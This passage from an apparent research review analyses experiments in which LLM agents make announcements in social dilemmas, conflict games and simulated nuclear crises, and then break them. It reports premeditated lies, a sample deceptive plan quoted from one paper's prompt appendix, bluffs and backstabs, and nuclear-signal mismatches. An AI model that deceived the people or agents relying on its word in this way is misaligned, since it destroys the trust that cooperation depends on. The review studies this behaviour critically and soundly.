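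| **Tragedy of the Commons** | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
| **Public Goods** | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| **Weakest Link** | 15 (76) | 0 | 25 (75) |

GPT-5.2 ranges from 15.3 to 96.7 per cent, Claude from 0 to 61.9 and Llama from 10.2 to 98.6. No model is consistently honest or dishonest, and their ranking by reliability changes from game to game. Llama is the least reliable of the three in Public Goods and the most reliable in the Tragedy of the Commons.

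The theory of cheap talk explains some of this. All three models broke relatively few announcements in Weakest Link, where a promise of full effort is self-committing, like a promise to hunt stag. A player who plans to make no effort also gains nothing from the efforts of others, so she has no reason to promise falsely. The five Claude agents earned the maximum of 5 points each in every round. But a low rate of broken announcements doesn't mean a group coordinated well. GPT-5.2 kept 85 per cent of its announcements in this game but averaged only 0.62 points.

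Shi and colleagues conclude that broken announcements are predominantly premeditated. This holds overall, but less consistently in individual games. The premeditated share exceeds 90 per cent in seven of the 17 set-ups with any broken announcements, and is below half in four. It is lowest, at 4.5 per cent, for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. When GPT-5.2 broke an announcement in that game, it had usually announced what it planned to do and then done something else, presumably because it had seen others offer to volunteer.

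"Impulsive" may be the wrong word for that. The agent is also prompted to plan how it will react to the announcements, and a plan such as "volunteer unless someone else does" would lead to this behaviour. The formula uses only the planned action, so an agent that follows a conditional plan is counted as having changed its mind. If several agents follow the same plan, they may all withdraw at once. GPT-5.2 averaged −0.73 in this game, compared with 0.8 for a group in which exactly one player volunteers.

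### What happened over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues describe four patterns over time. In some set-ups the models broke their announcements from beginning to end. GPT-5.2 did so at least 90 per cent of the time in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, and Llama at least 95 per cent of the time in El Farol. In others the rate dropped quickly. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and 6 per cent in the second, then mostly between 12 and 28 per cent. The decline was slower in Weakest Link, where Llama went from 72 to 10 per cent and GPT-5.2 from 57 to 11. The rate clearly rose only for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, from 10 per cent in the first round to between 31 and 38 per cent from the fourth round on. (Llama in that game fits none of the patterns. It fell from 98 to 41 per cent and then climbed back to about 70.)

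They call the quick drops in broken promises rapid learning toward honesty, but agents can become honest either by doing what they used to promise or by no longer promising it. Both happened in Public Goods, where GPT-5.2 and Claude began by breaking almost every announcement and ended by breaking fewer than one in ten. A group's average payoff in that game is 5 plus half its average contribution, so we can calculate contributions from payoffs. In the last round, GPT-5.2 earned 5.03, so its agents contributed almost nothing, and they announced as much. Claude earned 6.07, so its agents had gone from contributing nothing to contributing about 2 tokens each.

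### The Diner's Dilemma, dish by dish

In the Diner's Dilemma the expensive dish costs 8 and gives 10 points of enjoyment. The cheap one costs 2 and gives 5. If *k* of the five diners order the expensive dish, the bill is 8*k* + 2(5 − *k*) = 10 + 6*k*, and each diner pays a fifth of it, 2 + 1.2*k*. Their payoffs are therefore

expensive: 10 − (2 + 1.2*k*) = 8 − 1.2*k*

cheap: 5 − (2 + 1.2*k*) = 3 − 1.2*k*

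| Diners ordering expensive | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.0 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – |

(The paper's own list has the case of four expensive orders the wrong way round, with −1.8 going to the four.)

A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 in enjoyment and pays 1.2 more, so she is 3.8 better off whatever the others do. The other four also pay 1.2 more each, or 4.8 in total. This makes the game a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which ordering the expensive dish is defection.

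The GPT-5.2 agents announced "cheap", ordered expensive and earned 2.00 each in every round. Their average trust in one another was 1.17 on the 1-to-5 scale, so these lies probably didn't deceive anyone for long.

The Llama agents, by contrast, announced "expensive" in nearly every round and then all ordered the cheap dish, earning 2.99 on average. Their private plans described this in advance, so it counts as premeditated deception under the formula. But the broken announcements hurt nobody, and the group came close to the best shared result. Counting broken announcements therefore puts the most cooperative group in this game next to the least cooperative one. The trust scores don't separate the two groups either. Llama averaged 1.07, even lower than GPT-5.2, because the scale measures whether players do what they said they would.

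A player seems to have little reason to do this deliberately, since each cheap order lowers its payoff by 3.8 points. Llama behaved similarly in El Farol. Its average payoff of 0.01 implies that it stayed at home on 999 of 1,000 occasions, almost always after announcing that it would go. The announcements could have been meant to keep others out of the bar, but then the agent should have gone itself. The bar was empty, although two of the five agents could have earned 10 points each by going.

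### Mixed groups

Results changed sharply when Shi and colleagues had different models play together. These are the average payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma when one agent used a different model from the other four and announced first.

| The single agent | The other four | The single agent earned | Each of the four earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
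| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama lost to both other models whether it was alone or in the majority, and the gaps were present from the first round. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments and adjusting its own choice to fit, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. If so, Llama is in the position of the believers in Crawford's account of D-Day. A lone Llama agent earned even less when it announced last, 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

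This explanation can be checked against the published averages. In the two groups where a lone Llama agent announced first, the payoffs are possible only if the other four agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time, so the announcements they broke must have been the ones in which they said "cheap". GPT-5.2 broke 79 per cent of its announcements in these groups, but Claude broke only 14 per cent. Shi and colleagues also report how often Llama's order matched the others' announcements. Together, these figures show roughly what Llama ordered after each kind of announcement.

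| | Among GPT-5.2 agents | Among Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| **The others announced "cheap"** | 79% | 14% |
| **Llama ordered cheap** | 31% | 52% |
| **… when another agent had said "cheap"** | about 40% | about 75% |
| **… when another agent had said "expensive"** | almost never | about 50% |

The explanation fits the first column well, since Llama ordered the cheap dish only when the GPT-5.2 agents falsely said that they would too. It fits the second column badly, because Llama lost more among the Claude agents even though they usually told it the truth. About four fifths of its cheap orders there came in rounds when the Claude agents announced "expensive". In most of those rounds Llama had also announced "expensive", as it did among its own copies. Llama does seem to respond to what others say, but its largest losses came mainly from its habit of announcing "expensive" and then ordering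 the cheap dish, which works only when all the players do it.

One agent can earn far more than others without exploiting them. Shi and colleagues write that the payoff gaps in El Farol were minimal, below 0.40, but their detailed results show a lone Claude agent earning 7.40 among four Llama agents that earned 0.04 each. The Llama agents were again announcing that they would go to the bar and then staying at home, so it was almost empty when Claude went despite their announcements. The Llama agents lost nothing by this, since they earned about as little when they played only each other.

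The results for groups with two minority agents need more caution. In the Diner's Dilemma, two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 more than the others, whereas a single Llama agent earned less, and the paper doesn't explain why. Some labels may have been swapped. In El Farol, for example, a lone Claude agent broke 46 per cent of its announcements and the Llama majority broke 99 per cent, but with two Claude agents the figures are 97 per cent for Claude and 52 per cent for Llama.

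Claude and GPT-5.2 treated each other more evenly. Both ordered the expensive dish in every round and earned 2.00 each. In the first round, both announced "cheap" and broke about 90 per cent of their announcements. Shi and colleagues report that by the fourth round both were truthfully announcing "expensive", and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to about 4.0, even though neither had started to cooperate. The agents rated each other as trustworthy because they were now honest about what they were going to do, much as the receivers in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment trusted people who had openly defected.

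This account fits the groups with one GPT-5.2 agent and four Claude agents, where GPT-5.2 broke 21 per cent of its announcements over all ten rounds and Claude broke 10 per cent. In groups with one Claude agent and four GPT-5.2 agents, the rates were 44 and 66 per cent, too high for both models to have stopped making false announcements by the fourth round. Which model was in the majority apparently mattered, although everyone's payoff was the same.

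### Did the prompts suggest lying?

The prompts never tell an agent to deceive, but they would give the idea to an agent that had never considered making a false announcement. They ask for its plan and its announcement separately. The final prompt asks for its "ACTUAL action" and describes this choice as private and as determining its "real payoff". On the trust scale used after each round, the lowest score is labelled "will definitely defect/lie".

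A more serious possibility is that the experiment gave the models instructions in how to deceive. The announcement prompt printed in the paper's appendix includes a private plan to say "cheap", gain the others' trust and then order the expensive dish, and every model may have seen it.

The text is more likely an example of the prompt after the program has filled it in. It appears where the program repeats the agent's own plan back to it, next to made-up announcements from the other players. It would make no sense in a game about catching fish, and Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link would be surprising if every prompt had contained a sample lie. But the paper never explicitly states that the text is only an example, and settling the question would require the program's code.

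Four of the same researchers later examined whether the earlier premeditation came from the models or from the experimental setup. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents into a simulated settlement where they gathered resources and wrote to each other freely. The agents received their goals as a story, and no prompt mentioned deception or strategy.

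Deception still occurred, most often among agents whose goals were fully aligned, at 28.65 per cent of messages, compared with 21.65 per cent among competing agents and 19.31 per cent in mixed groups. Aligned agents' deception was mostly impulsive, with 4.23 impulsive rounds for every premeditated one, whereas competing agents' deception was mostly premeditated, with 4.01 premeditated rounds for every impulsive one.

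The plans also took a different form. In 61 to 93 per cent of premeditated rounds, the agents planned to withhold information rather than make something up, and so sent no deceptive message. In *When Agents Lie*, every agent has to announce an action, so one that wants to hide its plan has to lie. The rules may therefore account for some of the lies. The new experiment can't show how many, because it changed the model, the game and the goals as well as the prompts. In *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis that brings these studies together, Shi (2026) likewise concludes that deception between models is not a single phenomenon and that its form depends on the setting.

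### Announcements the model did not choose

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a companion study without repeated rounds, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned announcements to the models rather than letting them write their own. They told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. They tested every possible combination of announcements in the same six games, for groups of three, four and five players. They asked each of nine models about each situation five times and counted the most common answer as its decision.

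The models broke 56.6 per cent of the announcements on average, and group size made almost no difference. Because the researchers assigned the announcements, every model had the same incentives to break them, but the percentage is hard to interpret because a model can break announcements without deciding to mislead anyone. For example, a model that always orders the expensive dish will keep every "expensive" announcement and break every "cheap" one, so its score depends on how many of each the researchers assign. If they assign every contribution in Public Goods equally often, a model that never contributes will break five announcements out of six.

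Broken announcements are more informative when sorted by who gains. To find who gains, the study compares the result with what would have happened if the model had kept its word, assuming everyone else does what they announced. The last column shows how often models broke an announcement in each of these ways when the situation allowed it.

| | Effect on the model's payoff | Effect on the group | Frequency when possible |
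|---|---|---|---|
| **Win-win** | Gain | No loss | 72.9% |
| **Selfish** | Gain | Loss | 38.4% |
| **Altruistic** | No gain | Gain | 27.7% |
| **Sabotaging** | No gain | No gain | 19.3% |

For example, if two players have announced that they will volunteer, one can withdraw and gain a point while the group still has a volunteer, which is a win-win deviation. Ordering the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one is selfish. A sole volunteer who withdraws counts as sabotaging, though she may be gambling that someone else will step in.

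Models took win-win opportunities to deviate almost twice as often as selfish ones. They may have been reluctant to harm the group, but they may instead have been responding to other differences between the games, because the two kinds of opportunity arise mostly in different games. El Farol and the Volunteer's Dilemma offer no selfish deviations, and in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods every profitable deviation is selfish.

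The study also had GPT-5.1 rate 20,428 of the models' explanations for breaking their announcements. A score of 1 meant the explanation never mentioned the announcement, and a 5 meant it reasoned strategically about deviating from it. Most explanations from most models scored low. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were usually pursuing payoffs without reflection rather than deceiving deliberately.

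The evidence for that is limited, because the models were prompted only for "brief reasoning", and a short answer can easily leave out the announcement. The conclusion seems to conflict with *When Agents Lie*, where the private plan already included breaking the announcement in about four fifths of the cases where a model broke it, but a model given its announcement by the researchers could not have planned it as a lie. The two studies also differ in their prompts, models and number of rounds, so comparing them can't show that repeated play makes models more deliberate.

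Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested 18 models in two-player games similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma, using a preregistered method, and let them write freely to the other player. Without being told to deceive, all of the models misrepresented their actions in at least some conditions, generally more often when it would benefit them. Models that were better at reasoning also tended to deceive more.

*When Agents Lie* doesn't show that newer models are less honest, although that last result might suggest it. Averaged over the six games, Llama 4 Maverick, the oldest of the paper's three models, broke 64 per cent of its announcements when playing with copies of itself. GPT-5.2 broke 48 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, 33 per cent. Three models from three companies are too few to establish that newer models are more honest. The nine models in the companion study date from late 2024 to late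 2025, and Taylor and Bergen's are from April 2025 or earlier, so none of these rates can replace a test of current models.

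## What changes when messages or memory are switched on

Counting broken announcements shows only how often models depart from what they said. To measure how messages affect play, a researcher has to run the same game with and without them, as Duffy and Feltovich did with their students. Several experiments now make this comparison with language models. Others vary the information models have about earlier rounds, or the expected length of the game.

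### One sentence before each move

Lorè and colleagues used four small models that anyone can download and inspect: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Each has 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds without knowing how many rounds there would be. The four games use the same payoffs in different orders.

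| A player's points when | Both choose A | Only the partner chooses B | Only the player chooses B | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| **Snowdrift** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Harmony** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Snowdrift is another name for Chicken. In Harmony, A is the better choice whatever the partner does. In all four games, two players who both choose A do better than two who both choose B, so A can count as cooperation.

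Each game had six cover stories, including a neutral one and others about friendship, business and diplomacy. With four models, there were 96 combinations of game, story and model. Lorè and colleagues ran 19,200 pairs in total, including those with messages and those without.

Their main measure is how often a player changes its action from one round to the next. Ten rounds give nine opportunities to switch, so a player who chooses A five times and then B five times has a switching rate of 1/9, or 11 per cent. A player who ignores the past and picks A with probability *p* in every round switches with probability

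2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than one half. A rate well above 50 per cent therefore means that the player is alternating systematically. A low rate means only that play is steady, since a player who always defects never switches.

On average, the models switched 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with one-sentence messages. The fall was statistically significant in 71 of the 96 combinations. In five others, all with cover stories about friends or colleagues, messages significantly increased switching. The averages differ widely between models.

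| Switching rate, per cent | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen** | 94 | 11 |
| **Granite** | 92 | 18 |
| **Falcon** | 37 | 29 |
| **Gemma** | 32 | 17 |

Qwen and Granite account for almost nine tenths of the average fall. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of the Qwen agents and 83.2 per cent of the Granite agents switched at all nine opportunities. In Harmony, both agents alternated throughout in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs. In about three quarters of those pairs they alternated in step, so each agent scored 5 points in one round and nothing in the next, when both could have scored 5 every time.

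Retaliation can't explain this alternation. Two tit-for-tat players who both choose A will both choose A again, and two who choose different actions will swap, so they never move together from A to B. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may simply avoid repeating the letter they last wrote, though testing this would require presenting the earlier rounds differently. If they are right, the alternation has little to do with strategy, and writing a sentence between two moves might interrupt it.

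Messages also increased cooperation and payoffs in every game.

| | Choosing A, without messages | Choosing A, with messages | Points per round, without | Points per round, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 59% | 82% | 2.34 | 2.74 |
| **Snowdrift** | 62% | 84% | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 71% | 89% | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| **Harmony** | 70% | 90% | 3.40 | 4.43 |

Changes in what players expected of each other can't explain the improvement in Harmony, where the best choice doesn't depend on the partner. Some of the rise in the other games probably also comes from the end of the alternation, which had kept cooperation close to 50 per cent in Qwen and Granite. But agents that stopped alternating could have settled on B instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where B has the higher payoff, Qwen's cooperation rose from 44 to 91 per cent, so the messages both ended its alternation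 and moved it towards cooperation.

Unlike the announcements that Shi and colleagues studied, these messages stated no intention that an agent could keep or break, because the prompt told agents not to disclose their choice of action. It also told them that messages were strategic tools and that the other player might not follow through. Agents in the version without messages received none of these instructions, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the messages and the instructions.

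### What the words contributed

Lorè and colleagues then replayed games that had included messages, keeping the history fixed and changing only the text just before the next move. They used the probabilities the model gave to A and B to calculate how much switching to expect. These are the results for Qwen, compared with showing no message in that round.

| Text before the move | Fall in expected switching, percentage points |
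|---|---|
| **The partner's message** | 12.9 |
| **Qwen's own message, labelled as the partner's** | 13.1 |
| **Four unrelated facts, such as "The sky is blue"** | 7.4 |
| **The same four facts, labelled as the partner's message** | −8.2 |

Sentences unrelated to the game thus produced more than half of the effect of the partner's message. The words still mattered, because the same irrelevant facts made Qwen less steady when they appeared to come from the partner. In Granite, the partner's latest message had almost no effect, although messages had cut its switching by 73.5 points over whole games. Its steadiness must have come from something that built up during the game, perhaps earlier messages or those it had written itself.

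Another set of replays paired each of the partner's possible last actions with each of two standard messages. In one message, the partner said it would pursue the mutually beneficial outcome, and in the other it said it would put its own score first. After the partner chose A, Gemma's expected switching was 12 points higher with the selfish message than with the friendly one. After the partner chose B, it was 24 points higher with the friendly message. The other models also switched more, to varying degrees, when the partner's message did not fit its last action. People did worse when the two conflicted.

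The last experiment altered the models while they were playing. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on to the next. Lorè and colleagues recorded the activations of Qwen and Falcon in the Prisoner's Dilemma after friendly messages and after selfish ones. They averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *d* along which the activations for the two kinds of message differ. In new games, they removed that component from the activations *h* each time the model chose an action:

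*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

The models still wrote their messages as normal. Both have 28 layers, and removing the component from any of the layers tested up to the 18th did not significantly increase switching. Removing it at layer 22, however, raised Qwen's switching rate from 6 to 70 per cent. Falcon's largest increase was 58 percentage points, at layer 20. Qwen had gone back to alternating confidently rather than choosing at random, since its average uncertainty was about that of a 97-to-3 choice.

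Steady play in these two models therefore depends on something in the later layers, but it is less clear what. Lorè and colleagues didn't remove random directions for comparison, so other damage to the same layers might also have brought back the alternation. The friendly and selfish messages favour different actions, so the direction may represent a preference for A rather than anything about communication. The experiment also doesn't show that messages steadied play by acting on this direction.

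Lorè and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to larger models, and there are good reasons to doubt that the effect would be as large. Most of it came from breaking two models' near-perfect alternation, so a model without that habit would have less to gain. Gemma and Falcon, which alternated far less, also improved far less. The models in this experiment also had to answer with a single letter, whereas the strongest models often reason at length before they act. That reasoning may make a sentence about the colour of the sky less likely to influence their choice.

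### Fewer wars before anyone had read a message

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested larger commercial models in a game about conflict. In each period, two copies of the same model each choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends when either attacks. The outcomes are ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with attack as defection, and the prompt gives this ranking in words, without numbers.

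Each model played 20 games without messages and 20 in which both agents could write to a public log. Every game lasted ten periods, but the agents did not know the length in advance. The percentages for individual models below are calculated from the averages Chupilkin reports.

| Games ending in war, per cent | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 95 | 90 |
| **Gemini** | 90 | 50 |
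| **GPT-5 Mini** | 75 | 30 |
| **Claude Sonnet** | 0 | 0 |
| **All four** | 65 | 42.5 |

Chupilkin concludes that communication reduces conflict by enabling signalling and reciprocity. The agents used the log to build trust. GPT-5, for instance, proposed that each side declare "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period before attacking, so that neither would fear a surprise.

But the timing of the wars makes this explanation hard to accept. As Chupilkin describes the design, agents see each other's messages only in later periods. Without messages, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, and with messages 33 of the 34 did. Almost all of the difference between the two versions therefore arose before any agent had read a message. Among the games that got past the first period, 28 of 29 stayed peaceful without messages and 46 of 47 with them, so there were hardly any later wars for messages to prevent.

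The agents may still have been responding to the prospect of talk. If an agent expects messages to help keep the peace later, it has more reason not to end the game immediately. That would be an effect of communication, even though no message had caused it. Alternatively, the mention of a public channel may have made the situation seem more like diplomacy. The paper includes the prompt only for the version without messages, so readers cannot compare the wording. One way to separate these possibilities would be to announce a public log but omit the other agent's messages from it.

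The wars that still broke out when agents could exchange messages were also more often one-sided. Only one agent attacked in 79 per cent of them, compared with 48 per cent of wars without messages. Chupilkin thinks that communication is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. But simultaneous attacks also become rarer if each agent attacks less often for any reason.

In another version, again without messages, Chupilkin told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods. The limit had already been ten, so only the agents' knowledge changed. All 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period, and Claude Sonnet went from no wars to war in every game. This is close to the unravelling that theory predicts when players know which round is last, and closer than people usually get. Some agents wrote out the textbook argument, reasoning back from the tenth period to the first.

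### Permission to lie, and a record of who has lied

Announcements do reach other players in time in Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* The players are 20 agents run by GPT-5 mini, each linked to about five neighbours, in a game of up to 40 turns. Every agent has polluting industry, clean industry and military force. It can attack one neighbour per turn, and if it has the larger force it takes some of that neighbour's industry. Polluting industry and excess military force use up a shared natural resource, and if the resource runs out, everyone loses. (The researchers also told the agents, falsely, that clean industry could restore it.)

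In most versions, agents told their neighbours whom, if anyone, they would attack in the next turn. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these announcements with what the agents then did, and sorted the mismatches into three kinds. An agent could threaten an attack and not carry it out (a bluff), attack someone other than the neighbour it had named (a diversion), or promise peace and then attack (a backstab).

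The share of announcements that did not match the next action rose from 44 per cent when the prompt did not mention lying to 65 per cent when it said that agents were allowed to lie. Diversions doubled from 17 to 34 per cent of announcements. Bluffs, calculated by subtracting the other kinds from the total, increased less, from roughly 26 to 30 per cent. Backstabs remained rare, at 0.4 to 2 per cent.

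Since the game was otherwise the same, the 21-point increase is good evidence that a brief permission to lie can change how agents behave. The title's claim that lying emerges without permission is harder to support. Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, but a turn passes between the announcement and the action. During that turn the named neighbour may arm itself or lose its industry to another agent, and an agent that then picks a better target has changed its mind rather than lied. To catch such cases, Shi and colleagues asked for a private plan, but this experiment did not. Some of the 44 per cent may well be lies, but the design cannot show how many.

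The low rate of backstabs doesn't necessarily mean that agents kept their promises of peace. The rate is a share of all announcements, so an agent that seldom promises peace can have a low rate even if it breaks most of those promises.

Some versions also gave each agent a summary of how truthful its neighbours had been. The Pittsburgh students became more honest when their next partner could catch a lie, but the GPT-5 mini agents' overall rate of mismatches hardly changed. Backstabs did become even rarer, and the share of runs in which the shared resource ran out fell from 13 per cent to zero. The summaries may have helped agents judge which threats to take seriously.

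Letting agents announce attacks had mixed effects. The share of runs that ended with the resource exhausted fell from 40 to 7 per cent, but the number of attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 per cent. Oddly, survival was higher when agents were allowed to lie. It was 40 per cent rather than 26 when they had no record of their neighbours' truthfulness, and 47 per cent rather than 32 when they had one.

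### Memory without talk

Other experiments leave out messages and study how models use a record of past moves. Bhandary and colleagues cite one of the first, *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023), as evidence that models struggle in coordination games.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) collected nearly 32,000 decisions by models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In its seven tournaments, models from OpenAI, Google and, in one case, Anthropic played each other and simple programmed strategies such as tit for tat. At every move, the prompt gave the full history of the match, up to 20 moves, and the chance that the match would end after that round. Strategies gained or lost copies in the next phase depending on how well they scored.

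The payoffs are the same as in Ana and Bo's game, where a threat to defect forever can support steady cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half. Here is how often the newer pair of models cooperated.

| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 85% | 88% |
| **75%** | 77% | 87% |
| **25%** | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory recommends, cooperating when the game was expected to last long enough and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the conditions where it had least to gain by cooperating. In that tournament Gemini grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 players, while GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. But their scores differed only slightly, with Gemini earning 2.21 points per move and GPT-4o mini 2.17. Payne and Alloui-Cros also designed the rules to magnify such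 differences and ran each tournament only once.

When the chance of another round is 25 per cent, about three moves in four are opening moves, with no history to remember. The collapse in Gemini's cooperation was therefore mostly a response to the game length stated in the prompt. Every prompt after the first round included the history, so the tournaments show how models react when they expect fewer future rounds, rather than when they remember fewer past ones.

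In the tournament with three models, all of them cooperated in more than 92 per cent of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini had realized its opponents could reciprocate. A simpler explanation is that this tournament left out several programmed strategies that defect without provocation, so a model that usually returns cooperation would have cooperated more often anyway.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation, using the same models and games for each. The six models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, and two others in which it takes several steps of reasoning to see why a selfish player would not cooperate. The scale below runs from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 100, the payoff when everyone cooperates.

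| Version of the game | Average score |
|---|---|
| **A single round** | 7 |
| **Repeated with the same partner** | 59 |
| **A new partner each round, with that partner's record** | 32 |
| **The same, with the records of the partner's past partners too** | 23 |
| **A mediator that can act for the players** | 70 |
| **Binding contracts with payments between players** | 80 |

In a single round, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games. When models kept playing the same partner, scores rose to more than half of what full cooperation would bring. In a simulation where the more successful models gradually replaced the others, scores reached 99 percent of the full-cooperation level.

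These agents saw the last three rounds, and there was an 80 per cent chance of another round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also tried two and four rounds of memory, and chances of 70 and 90 per cent. These changes made little difference when partners stayed together. That isn't surprising, because tit for tat needs to remember only one round, and all three chances are above the level that cooperation requires. A test with no memory would be more informative. Moving from a single round to a repeated game adds both a record of past rounds and the prospect of future ones, so the rise from 7 to 59 can't show how much the record contributes by itself.

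A record of how a stranger had treated other people helped much less, and adding more of the stranger's history reduced cooperation. In theory, the extra information is useful because it can show whether a partner who defected last round was exploiting a cooperator or punishing a cheat, but the models seem not to have used it that way. Cooperation among strangers was also lower when the record of past rounds was longer, perhaps because models handle long histories badly.

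The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Partners have no record at the start of a game, so this difference may reflect a general decline in cooperation after the first round rather than a reaction to good behaviour. When a partner had just defected, the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium in nearly all of these versions if the game is likely enough to continue, though they prove a weaker result for the version with only the partner's own record. Universal defection can also be an equilibrium, as under the folk theorem. The contracts that performed best work like the deposit that Ana left with a referee. Each agent proposes a set of payments tied to actions, the group votes on the proposals, and the winning contract binds those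 who accept it. The contract can make cooperation more rewarding than defection within a single round, without any memory. None of the versions allowed ordinary messages, so the experiment does not show how much of this gain promises alone could have achieved.

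## Simulated nuclear crises between models

In *CoopEval*, models did best when binding contracts made cooperation worthwhile. Nobody can enforce a contract between rival nuclear powers, so each has to judge the other by its past statements and actions. Payne simulated such crises in the experiment described earlier, where signals reach the rival too late to influence its move. The players choose from a graded list of actions, so a model can go slightly or far beyond what it announced.

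### Two leaders and a ladder

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. In each game, one player was President Alpha, whose state had 1,944 nuclear warheads but the weaker army, and the other was Premier Beta, whose state had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

The 30 possible actions come from the escalation ladder of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The program assigns each action a value, but the models read only a description of the action.

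| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| **−95 to −5** | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| **0** | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| **3 to 100** | Eleven steps from formal protests to all-out conventional war |
| **125 to 350** | Nuclear signalling, posturing, demonstration and threat |
| **450 to 725** | Nuclear strikes, from a single tactical one to several |
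| **850 and 950** | Threats to destroy cities |
| **1000** | Strategic nuclear war, an attack on the capital and population centres |

After each turn, the side that took the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of 5 points wins the game outright. Threats against cities count as only 350 in this calculation until one side uses a nuclear weapon.

Each turn has three phases. The model first assesses the situation, the rival's honesty and its own skill at forecasting. It then predicts the rival's next action. Finally it writes a signal, which may include a conditional threat, and chooses an action.

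The program shows each model what the rival signalled and did over the last five turns, and labels each pair as a match or an escalation. A nuclear-level action far beyond the signal also goes into a second list, headed "significant past deceptions". Entries there lose about 15 per cent of their weight each turn, so one would still have about a fifth of its weight after ten turns. (Another passage gives both sides the complete history, in which case the fading would matter less.)

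Any action at 125 or above can trigger one of the accidents described earlier, and only the side that suffers the accident knows it was unintended. Accidents are more likely when the assessed risk of miscalculation is higher.

### Who kept to their signals

Payne compared each action with its signal and recorded the models' ratings of their rivals' credibility. "Resolve" in the table means following through on stated goals and threats, a longer-term test than whether a single action matches its signal.

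| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action matched the signal** | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| **Action was higher** | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| **Action was lower** | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| **Average gap, in ladder points** | +27 | −8 | +14 |
| **Rivals rated its signals highly credible** | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| **Rivals rated its signals not credible** | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| **Rivals rated its resolve highly credible** | 46% | 51% | 26% |

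The ratings follow the match rates closely, so the models used the record. Gemini fell short of its signals slightly more often than it exceeded them, although Payne writes that it exceeded them at all levels.

An action matches the signal if it is within 50 points of it, which is a lenient test at the bottom of the ladder and a strict one higher up. A model that announces military exercises (40) and launches a full-scale assault (80) has matched its signal, but one that announces a nuclear demonstration (250) and makes a nuclear threat (350) has not, although it went up only one rung. A model that mostly avoids nuclear options will therefore look more reliable. GPT-5.2's match rate can't be compared with the share of announcements it kept in Shi and colleagues' games, both for this reason and because the rival reads the signal too late.

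Payne argues that GPT-5.2 lost the games without deadlines because its rivals trusted it to hold back. He cites its resolve rating of 51 per cent, the highest of the three models, but that figure covers all 21 games. Its rating was 43 per cent in the games without deadlines, below Claude's 46, and 67 per cent in the games with deadlines, where it escalated much further. Some rivals also described GPT-5.2 as a bluffer that made nuclear threats and then did something milder. At least some of its losses may have come from making threats its rivals did not believe, a danger described in Sartori's theory of diplomacy.

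### Claude's overshoots

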